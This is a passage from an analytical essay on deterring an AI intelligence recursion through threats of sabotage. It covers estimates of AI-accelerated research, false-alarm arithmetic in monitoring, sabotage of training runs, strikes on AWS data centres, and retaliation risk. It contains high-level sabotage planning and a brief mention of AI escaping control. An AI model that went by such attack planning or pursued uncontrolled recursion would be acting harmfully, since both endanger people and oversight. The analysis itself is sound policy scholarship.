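METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, then examined the claim from inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

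Anthropic's capability index, the benchmark behind this estimate, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

For AI to double the rate of overall progress, it has to speed up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who is at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates this speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on how much computing power developers use in training and how efficiently they use it. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods require both researchers' labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C. In a simple model that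 weights the two equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to √(L × C). With C unchanged, effective labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research is faster, so Cotra estimates that effective labour is now multiplied by around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Anthropic has its own warning threshold for this, called dramatic acceleration. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing for a public share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from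 its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

None of this amounts to a recursion as Hendrycks and Khoja define it, because people still direct the research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that to change soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that on 10 November they all considered a "Superhuman AI Researcher" likely to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define such a researcher's arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

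The group's methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, depending on how the group treats uncertainty about the inputs. Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research it has automated point to late 2027, and its staff's reports of their own productivity point to mid-2028. The group's main model gives a median of February 2027 when it keeps only the scenarios that match METR's estimate. All of these forecasts could share an error, since METR's estimate for one company was the group's largest single source of evidence. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of so much acceleration by November.

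Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They must therefore think it quite possible that AI will reach this level less than a year after it automates AI research. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of "months to years" over an estimate of days, but it is closer to the short end of their range.

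The small-steps objection has held up better. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed without any single event that a rival could have called a violation. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A rival that waited for fully autonomous research before acting would not have responded to this speedup. To object to the speedup itself, it would have needed a much vaguer threshold.

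### What satellites and spies miss

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the most detailed case that detection would be unreliable. A state watching a rival could raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. American intelligence might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service and conclude that China is racing to superintelligence. Or the Americans might overlook a powerful new model architecture and fail to respond.

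Arnold argues that MAIM relies too heavily on chips, data centres and computing power. New algorithms, new architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models and needed much less infrastructure. Its developers partly credited algorithmic design. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. The surprise harmed nobody because R1 was a commercial product, not a bid for dominance, but intelligence services could also fail to notice an inexpensive step towards recursion.

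A recursion may not require a new building. From the outside, a data centre in which thousands of AI systems do research looks much like one in which they answer customers' questions, so rivals would need sources inside the company. Arnold thinks China has the easier task. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, as do others in allied European countries, and their security is lax. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps foreign analysts, but they are probably much harder to infiltrate. If so, the United States would have much weaker evidence than China and would have to guess more.

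Spying also gives the target a reason to hide its work. An agent who can report a laboratory's progress can usually steal its methods too. The laboratory can't tell which the agent wants, so it becomes more secretive, and the rival learns less. A state that fears sabotage may also spread false information to understate its progress. The rival needs time to assess such unreliable evidence, and Arnold doubts that it will have enough if progress comes in sudden bursts. A government with ambiguous evidence and a great deal to lose might attack before it had finished checking.

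Events at Anthropic provide a partial test of Arnold's argument. The company's public report in August said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. Outsiders could learn little more from released models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), those models show a single jump and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress, and the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased internal models are included. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

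So careful observers underestimated the change at an American company that publishes a lot about itself. A foreign intelligence service could estimate it more accurately by stealing the internal figures, but would still have to interpret them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain about how to combine it.

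Staff surveys, which a spy might steal fairly easily, have been especially hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April, called a fourfold speed-up of Anthropic's staff very unlikely. In May, METR described the company's survey as weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. By November, Cotra's calculation was consistent with a self-reported twelvefold speed-up. Standard tests are also becoming less useful. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models score too high on the company's best task-based tests of automated research for those tests to show further improvement.

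Another difficulty with a recursion line is that whether a project has crossed it depends on who did the research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that, after an earlier jump in capability, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to people and not to AI. Anthropic based this on interviews with the people involved, which it called the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Even a rival that measured the jump perfectly from outside would not have known whether it came from human ideas, which the line permits, or from AI systems, which the line might not permit.

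### What closer monitoring would reveal

Governments faced a similar problem over nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspections would have settled some doubtful cases, but they also offered opportunities for espionage. The negotiators failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Daley reads the numbers three and seven as political judgements, which no instrument could have made, about how much doubt each government could accept.

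Daley applies this to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare any AI training run above a certain size. Drawing on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, Daley compares missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Large computing clusters fall between the two because they are visible industrial installations, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm the size of a training run, a monitor might need data on the chips, their connections and network traffic. The same data could show how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work.

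Better analysis may not solve this. AI tools that can detect a forbidden training run from indirect signs can also infer a laboratory's schedule from its power use, hiring and chip failures. The laboratory's government then releases less data, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital cite that uncertainty and demand more intrusive access. Daley expects improvements in AI to speed up this cycle.

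Daley is discussing cooperative monitoring. The same conflict would probably be worse under threats of sabotage, because no agreement would limit what a foreign intelligence service collected or how it used the information, which might include choosing targets. Daley also thinks states will exchange warnings only if none of them expects a small lead to become permanent, but MAIM is based on the fear that one might.

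The timing of detection matters as much as its accuracy. If a monitor discovers a forbidden run only after the developers have trained and copied the model, the discovery is, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning". A saboteur could still destroy the data centre, but copies of the model might survive elsewhere.

### How often an alarm would be right

Even accurate intelligence can produce mostly false alarms if real violations are rare. Suppose a state suspects 1,000 projects, of which 50 are violations and 950 are harmless. Its spies detect 80 percent of the violations in time and wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless projects. They raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 30 percent of the alarms are correct.

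Now suppose inspectors examine each of these 135 projects. They also detect 80 percent of violations, but they raise false alarms about only 5 percent of harmless projects, and their errors are independent of the spies' errors.

| | Real violations (of 50) | Harmless projects (of 950) | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies raise an alarm | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Inspectors confirm it | 32 | 4.75 | 87% |

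Waiting for inspectors to confirm a violation removes nearly all the false alarms, but a state that did so would act on only 32 of the 50 violations, while espionage alone would have identified 40. If the inspectors clear a project that the spies had flagged, the chance that it is a violation falls to about 8 percent, which is still higher than the 5 percent chance before any spying or inspection. A frightened government might therefore distrust a clean report with some justification.

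How much certainty a government wants before attacking depends on which mistake it fears more. With espionage alone, attacking makes sense if missing a real violation would be more than about 2.4 times as bad as attacking a harmless project (95 divided by 40). After confirmation, that threshold falls to 0.15 times. Governments that believed Arnold's account of the stakes, in which a missed breakthrough could mean permanent domination by a rival, might well attack at 30 percent certainty.

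The results are sensitive to the share of projects that are real violations. An alarm from espionage would be right only about 7 percent of the time if that share were 1 percent instead of 5, and about 67 percent of the time if it were 20 percent. A vague red line causes a deeper problem. Two governments with perfect information could still disagree about which projects were violations, and any detection rate would then mean different things to them.

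The 87 percent figure also assumes that the inspectors' errors are independent of the spies' errors. The inspectors would wrongly accuse 47.5 of the 950 harmless projects, and if the errors are independent, only about 5 of those would be among the 95 that the spies had already flagged. But both might make the same mistake, such as treating a large stock of chips as a sign of a secret project. In the worst case, all 47.5 would be among the 95. Confirmed alarms would then consist of 32 real violations and 47.5 harmless projects, so only about 40 percent would be correct. That is about ten percentage points better than the spies alone, even though the inspectors are as accurate as before.

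If the inspectors only repeat a file from an intelligence service, they add no new evidence, and the figure stays at 30 percent. Acting on a tip is harmless if the inspectors then take their own measurements.

Spies and inspectors can also miss the same violations. If each examined all 1,000 projects and their errors were independent, only 2 of the 50 violations would escape both. If the same concealment worked equally well against both, 10 would escape, as many as with espionage alone, and a second clean report would add almost no reassurance.

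## What cyber and physical attacks can do to an AI project

A government that acts on an alarm needs an attack that will delay the project long enough to matter. Developers can keep copies of a model's weights and code in several places, but chips, power supplies and cooling equipment can take months or years to replace. Attacks on the weights and code therefore tend to delay a project less than attacks on the equipment, unless they reach every copy.

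### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible responses on an escalation ladder that runs from espionage to open war. They want rivals to make the order clear in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger conflict. A state would start with milder attacks and escalate only if they failed. The actions in this table come from their example, while the delays and methods of recovery are rough estimates.

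| Rung | Example actions | Likely delay | How the target recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | None directly | Tightens its security |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Days to a few months per run | Goes back to an earlier copy of the model, replaces faulty parts |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling data centres or power plants, deleting code | Days if the equipment survives, months if it does not | Restores backups, repairs power and cooling |
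| Kinetic attack | Striking data centres or power plants | Months or more for the site, possibly much less for the project | Moves the work elsewhere, rebuilds |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening assets unrelated to AI | Depends on the political outcome | Gives in or fights back |

Espionage doesn't delay a project, but the other rungs of the escalation ladder depend on it, because a saboteur has to know which systems matter and where they are. Hendrycks and colleagues list stealing a model's weights beside covert sabotage, but theft narrows the victim's lead without slowing its work. A rival that mainly fears falling behind might value that as much as a delay, while one that fears loss of control has less to gain, because a second government then has the dangerous model.

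Threats on the top rung against assets unrelated to AI are deterrence by punishment. They are meant to make the rival's leaders cancel the project themselves, so engineers cannot estimate how long the delay would be.

### Covert sabotage of a training run

Insiders or hackers might tamper with a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training is unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, which makes sabotage harder to spot. MIRI replies that developers track a model's performance closely during the main training run, so they might well notice interference before the end. They could then go back to the last good copy of the model.

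These claims are compatible. Engineers may see within days that a run is going badly and take much longer to learn why, but they can restart from an earlier copy without knowing the cause. The unpredictability of training would then do more to hide the saboteur than to prolong the delay, unless the saboteur still had access to the system, in which case the restarted run would fail too.

Suppose a training run should take 100 days and a saboteur begins to corrupt it on day 40. The engineers notice on day 70, investigate for ten days and restart from the copy they saved on day 40. The project loses 40 days. If they had noticed after two days, it would have lost 12. Even an attack that nobody discovers until the end delays the project by little more than the length of the run, which is months for a frontier model. To delay a project by a year or more in this way, a saboteur would have to succeed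 repeatedly against engineers who had become suspicious.

Making chips fail more often has a steadier effect. If failures waste a share *s* of the computing time, a run that needs *T* days takes *T*/(1 − *s*) days. Wasting a fifth of the time extends a 100-day run to 125 days. A developer with spare chips can add them to make up the lost time.

### Stuxnet and overt cyberattack

The best-known sabotage by software is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the centrifuges Iran uses to enrich uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert attacks on AI training to Stuxnet. MIRI cites it as a reason not to expect too much from such attacks, because even this successful one probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

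The 11 percent figure is a share of machines, but a deterring state cares about delay. If every centrifuge contributed equally and Iran replaced none of them, losing 11 percent would stretch 100 days of enrichment to about 112. The delay would be shorter if Iran replaced the lost machines quickly, and longer if engineers shut down healthy ones while they looked for the cause. MIRI's figure shows that the worm missed most of its possible targets, but MIRI does not estimate how much time Iran lost.

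The comparison may also understate what the same damage would do to AI training. In a large run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, and the failure of a few can halt all of them until engineers remove the faulty machines. A worm that ruined 11 percent of the chips would interrupt the whole run and then make the remaining work take about 12 percent longer. The interruption could easily cause the greater delay if the engineers did not trust the remaining machines.

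MIRI makes a better argument about the variety of hardware. A country's AI chips come in different makes, and different organisations operate them, so one cyberweapon is unlikely to reach them all. If an attack began destroying chips, the operators could also switch off the power, which would stop the training but save the remaining chips.

An overt attack on a power plant or a cooling system can shut down a data centre without harming its chips. If nothing breaks, the operator restarts when the power returns and loses only the work since the last saved copy. If the attack ruins large equipment, the operator has to wait for replacements. Deleting code does little damage unless the attacker also reaches the backups. Hendrycks and colleagues still want states to develop more cyberattacks against AI projects, because they prefer them to missile strikes and think kinetic attacks are probably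 unnecessary.

### Sabotage in tabletop exercises

Nobody has publicly tested a sustained sabotage campaign against a frontier AI project. The nearest substitute is the tabletop exercise, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined crisis. In MIRI's critique, Abecassis describes two such exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes could halt AI development, but acknowledges that the sample is limited.

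Such games are weak evidence about how much damage sabotage does, since the players and organisers decide that themselves, but they are better evidence about behaviour. Players who knew their own projects were vulnerable kept racing and put up with the losses, much as one would expect from the attrition argument for MAIM, and sabotage became a routine part of the competition.

Equal sabotage on both sides also favours whoever is ahead. Suppose the leader has a six-month advantage at the normal pace, and sabotage slows both projects to 70 percent of that pace. The follower now needs about eight and a half months to reach the leader's current position. The world gains time, which may be what a supporter of MAIM wants most, but the follower has not closed the gap. To catch up, it has to damage the leader's project more than the leader damages the follower's.

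### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Kinetic attacks are the only kind for which recent events provide good evidence. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel were bombing Iran, and Iran was retaliating against Gulf states that host American forces. The next day, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organisations. A drone strike near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, also damaged that site. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

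AWS divides its service into regions, and each region into availability zones, which are physically separate facilities with their own power, cooling and networks. A region is designed to keep working after losing one zone, but not two. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. They damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. 404 Media reported on the first day that about 60 services had failed. Customers of several large Emirati banks had trouble, as did users of Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app.

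AWS at first told customers only that "objects" had struck a data centre and caused sparks and fire. It confirmed the drone strikes nearly 36 hours after it first reported the disruption, according to The Stack.

The length of the outage depends on whether one measures it for the data centers or for their users, many of whom recovered quickly. EnterpriseAM, a business news service that itself relied on AWS, reported that Careem and several other apps were working again within days. EnterpriseAM came back online by moving to another AWS region and restoring the missing data by hand from its own systems.

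The buildings took far longer. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon* reported that AWS initially expected to need "at least a day" to restore power and connections, but soon stopped giving estimates. Drones hit the Bahrain site again a few weeks later. The spring's last reported strike, in early April, left several zones completely down, according to Tom's Hardware. On 30 April, AWS said that repairs would take several months. At that time, its status page listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

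After fighting resumed in July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had destroyed Amazon's main facility in Bahrain with cruise missiles in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation at the time, and noted that Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months.

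On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones. It also could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, where the damage exceeded what services spread over several zones could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). The company was replacing the equipment and gave no date for reopening. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that, according to AWS, most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy.

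### What Iran wanted from the strikes

The Iranian news agency Fars said that Iran had attacked the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Another Iranian agency, Tasnim, published a list of "legitimate targets" that included facilities of Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia.

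It is unknown whether the strikes hurt American forces. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's Claude. But Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said in DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States, though he thought some contractor data might have been in the Gulf.

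*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, considers it very unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites held any military work. It suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life and send a message to companies that support the US military. These are aims of punishment and do not include stopping an AI project. The reports do not describe frontier model training at any of the three sites.

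### From cloud services to a training run

The strikes show that relatively cheap drones can close a large data centre for more than half a year. But a single attack might not be enough, since Iran attacked the Bahrain site repeatedly and the war probably slowed repairs. A rival that wanted to keep a site closed might have to keep attacking it.

The effect on a training project is harder to infer. Careem recovered because its data existed elsewhere and other regions had room for it. A developer can save a model's weights elsewhere just as easily, but it then needs thousands of advanced chips in a suitable building to continue training. Such capacity is scarce, and Justin Copie, the head of a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce. A developer with only one suitable site might lose six months or more, which would meet Delaney's standard for a successful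 attack. A developer with several could take chips from its paying customers and resume within weeks, but it would lose revenue.

Losing chips would slow an intelligence recursion more than it would slow research directed by people. In Cotra's model, the rate of progress is proportional to √(L × C), where L is labour and C is computing power. While people do the research, an attack that destroys half the chips halves C but not L, and progress continues at about 71 percent of its former rate. Once AI systems do the research, their labour runs on chips too, so the same attack halves both L and C, and progress falls to half its former rate. This favours MAIM, whose supporters most want to stop recursions, although a recursion at half speed would still be fast.

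Iran hit buildings in nearby countries that hosted its enemy's companies. An attack on a data centre in the American or Chinese interior would need weapons with a much longer range or agents already inside the country, and the victim would be a nuclear power able to retaliate.

### Whether large data centres can be protected

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can make a frontier project safe from attack. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre and fly at more than five times the speed of sound. A state could bury its data centre, but that would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the largest supercomputers underground is difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later might be close to impossible. Insiders and hackers could still compromise a buried site, and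 rivals could sabotage it during construction or threaten a different target.

After the Iranian strikes, the UAE began to redesign its planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi as a network of data centres around the country, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The 5-gigawatt campus was to cover ten square miles and was one of the largest such projects outside the United States. Officials are considering underground buildings, with the most sensitive data inside mountains. The new design also includes interceptors and jammers for drones and missiles, and probably blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling.

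This is the clearest evidence so far of how a state responds to attacks on data centres on its territory. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that protection is expensive and incomplete, but UAE officials still want it. They want to defend against the drones and missiles of a regional power, which is easier than stopping Chinese or American hypersonic weapons. The plans are unfinished, and Reuters could not determine what they would cost or how long they would delay the project. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was continuing as planned.

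Secrecy is unlikely to help much. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map showing Stargate UAE, the campus's $30 billion first phase, as a possible target. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the complex was near an air base that hosts American troops. Its location had not been public. Threats may also deter tenants. OpenAI had not signed a lease more than a year after it agreed to take a fifth of the campus's capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But the talks had started long before the war, so the threat may not be the reason for the delay.

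Burying data centres and dispersing them suit different expectations about how soon the AI competition will be decided. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take six to ten years to build if an ordinary one took two. A government that began now would finish in the 2030s, well after 2027, when the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace human AI researchers. Burial can therefore protect a state that expects a long competition, but it offers little to one that expects the decisive period to come in the next two years.

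### Dispersal and the number of targets

A developer can disperse much faster if it already has data centres in several places. Suppose it has ten equal sites and needs any four of them to train its next model. An attacker has to disable at least seven to stop the training. If each attack independently has a 90 percent chance of success, attacking only seven sites disables them all about 48 percent of the time. Attacking all ten raises the chance of disabling at least seven to about 99 percent.

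In this example, the attacker has enough missiles to hit all ten data centres, but dispersal forces it to launch a much larger attack than it would need against one. Hendrycks and colleagues place a large-scale attack on many data centres on the top rung of their escalation ladder, alongside wider hostilities. A government that was ready to bomb one remote building might consider that too dangerous, in which case dispersal would protect the project.

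Spreading the chips for one run across distant sites slows training, because the chips have to exchange results over slower connections. If this wasted a quarter of the computing time, a 100-day run would take 133 days, a delay of about a month without any attack. Engineers can reduce the loss by having the sites exchange results less often, and better methods of distributed training would reduce it further.

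Backups cost little and preserve the model if a data centre is destroyed, but they don't replace the chips needed to run it. An attacker who also wanted to prevent the project from getting new chips could target the factories that make them. Hendrycks and colleagues list insider sabotage of those factories among the possible covert attacks. Such sabotage might cause the longest delay, but it would also affect every other user of the same factories, perhaps including the attacker.

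### Why MAIM's authors want projects to stay vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach formal understandings not to build these defences. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences because a protected country would have less to fear from retaliation and might be tempted to strike first. A rival that saw the defences going up might also attack before they were ready. Similarly, a state that fortified its data centres would seem to be preparing to race, and rivals would have a reason to sabotage the project while they still could. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states build large data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger cities.

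The advice that states agree to avoid hardening is in some tension with the claim that hardening hardly works. If it were hopeless, they would not need an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that rumours alone can frighten a rival. That is plausible, but it makes the stability of MAIM depend on what rivals believe about each other's defences. The example of dispersal suggests that they could reasonably believe some defences work.

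The treaty's task was also simpler, because a missile-defence system has one purpose and its large radars and interceptor sites are easy to see. Data centres are harder to judge. A company may disperse them to escape sabotage or to build where it can get electricity, and backup power protects against storms as well as saboteurs. An agreement would have to distinguish forbidden fortification from ordinary engineering, and governments could disagree about almost every case.

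The strikes in the Gulf also show that a data centre left exposed so that China or the United States can disable it is exposed to everyone else. Iran attacked the AWS sites as part of an ordinary war, and the people who lost service were mostly customers of banks, shops and delivery companies. The UAE has good reasons to protect its data centres that are unrelated to racing to superintelligence. Under a rule against fortification, such a state would have to accept attacks from its neighbours to preserve a balance between the great powers. An exception for defences against drones might help, since interceptors that stop drones may do little against hypersonic missiles.

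### Vulnerable to rivals, secure against thieves

The conflict is sharper in computer security. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect the weights of powerful models from theft by terrorists and other rogue actors, who could use them to build weapons. They also want rival states to be able to spy on the same developers, corrupt their training runs and steal their weights if necessary. Many defences that would obstruct rogue actors would also obstruct rival states.

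One compromise is a middle level of security that would keep out criminals and terrorists but not the best intelligence services. Delaney in effect recommends this, advising against the highest level of cybersecurity for governments that want the standoff. The compromise works only while those services are far more skilled than criminals and terrorists. AI that is good at hacking, one of the capabilities that MAIM's supporters worry about, would narrow the gap. An insider could also sell the weights to anybody. Once someone has stolen a copy, sabotaging the original project cannot remove it.

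A state could instead secure its models as well as possible and leave only its buildings exposed. This would make theft much harder while still allowing rivals to stop the project with missiles. But strong computer security would also remove most of the options milder than a physical attack. A rival that could no longer spy reliably or spoil a training run would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a data centre, with poorer information to guide the choice.

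Hendrycks and colleagues also briefly mention joint off-switches, which several states could use together to stop a project. In principle, a developer with such a switch could keep thieves out of its systems while still allowing rivals to stop the project. The switch would need protection, since anyone who took control of it could shut down a country's most advanced AI.

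## Retaliation and the risk of war

A state that can disable a rival's data centres still has to be willing to do it. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which an attack on their AI projects would leave intact. The saboteur's leaders would have to believe that the victim would accept the loss, or that they could bear its response.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation so likely that neither side attacks, then ask whether each holds for threats of sabotage. They judge that the conditions on the red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding do not hold, and that the other three are uncertain.

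| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Threats of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A missile launch | Research advances in small steps |
| Visibility | The victim sees missiles coming in time to react | Developers can hide projects, and rivals struggle to judge the danger |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | An attacker can imitate another state |
| Surviving ability to retaliate | Very likely | Unclear against future AI-enabled attacks |
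| Certainty of effect | The enemy cannot intercept the retaliation | The project may recover or move |
| Control | Warheads do not launch themselves | AI systems may escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know all of this | Few governments think in these terms |

The ability to retaliate has a different role in nuclear deterrence than in deterrence by sabotage. It restrains a nuclear attacker because the victim's surviving missiles would destroy the attacker's country. Sabotaging an AI project leaves the victim's whole nuclear arsenal intact, which gives the saboteur a reason to hold back.

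Sabotage is also less certain to achieve its purpose than nuclear retaliation. Retaliation only has to cause terrible damage, which a small part of an arsenal can do, while sabotage has to keep a project stopped or at least delay it for a long time. The saboteur risks war immediately for a delay whose length it cannot predict.

### Pre-emption and the nuclear peace

Hendrycks and Khoja consider these the wrong tests. They argue that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution because it relies on pre-emption. They add that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though events have strained its assumptions, such as rational leaders and a secure second strike (the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack).

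This explains well what it takes to stop a project, but not whether a state would dare to attack one, because the victim decides whether to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Mazarr replies that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". In this account, peace held because neither superpower could launch a successful first strike and each had a force that would survive to retaliate. MAIM, by contrast, would make the first strike a standing policy. Mazarr concedes that both superpowers experimented with first-strike weapons and plans for fighting a nuclear war, but argues that their senior leaders always recognised that large-scale nuclear strikes were futile.

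In a crisis, a government whose missiles would survive an attack can wait when a warning looks doubtful, but one that has to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds may lose its only chance by waiting. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that this pressure to act early could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The danger is smaller if an intelligence recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but a government would have to be confident of that estimate before it could relax.

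### What a saboteur would risk

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection is that the target can deter sabotage too. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. If such warnings have protected the US power grid, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, they should also discourage China from disabling the power plants that supply American data centres. Only milder sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, would clearly not be covered by these warnings.

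Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, considers that kind of attack less dangerous. Stokes writes in *Superpowers and AGI* that cyberattacks on AGI projects "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", because states already treat cyberattacks to some extent as normal behaviour short of war. *A former Obama official is now talking about bombing Chinese data centers* (Mark 2026) quotes the passage. However, a corrupted training run usually delays the victim by only weeks or a few months, so a nuclear-armed rival could most easily live with the threats it would find easiest to believe.

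Threats of missile strikes have the opposite problem. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might need to hit far fewer if the most advanced training depended on a handful of sites. Even then, it would be bombing a nuclear power's territory, which neither country has done to the other.

Delaney thinks the US government would probably take a more active part in managing the risks if China sabotaged an American AI company. China might hope that the government would instead treat the sabotage as the company's problem, since private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI.

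A calculation with invented numbers shows what a saboteur's leaders would have to believe. Suppose they consider domination by a rival as bad as nuclear war, with a loss of 100 in either case, and think there is a 30 percent chance of being dominated if they do nothing. An attack would halve that chance, but would start a nuclear war with probability r. If they do nothing, their expected loss is 30, so attacking is better if

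30 > 100r + (1 − r) × 15,

which means that r has to be below about 18 percent. If they think domination only 5 percent likely, r has to be below 2.6 percent. A government that believes superintelligence is close and decisive could accept a frightening risk of war, while one that regards AI as an ordinary technology would accept very little.

The risk also accumulates if the saboteur has to keep attacking. Suppose each attack had a 2 percent chance of starting a war, independently of the others. Nine attacks, as in the earlier example of delay by attrition, would then have about a 17 percent chance of starting a war.

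A crisis elsewhere could make any single attack more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to escalate into war. If China shut down American power plants during such a crisis, US commanders might not know whether it wanted to stop a training run or was about to invade Taiwan.

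Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Both governments might then expect to win, so neither would have much reason to back down.

### RAND's study of preventive attack

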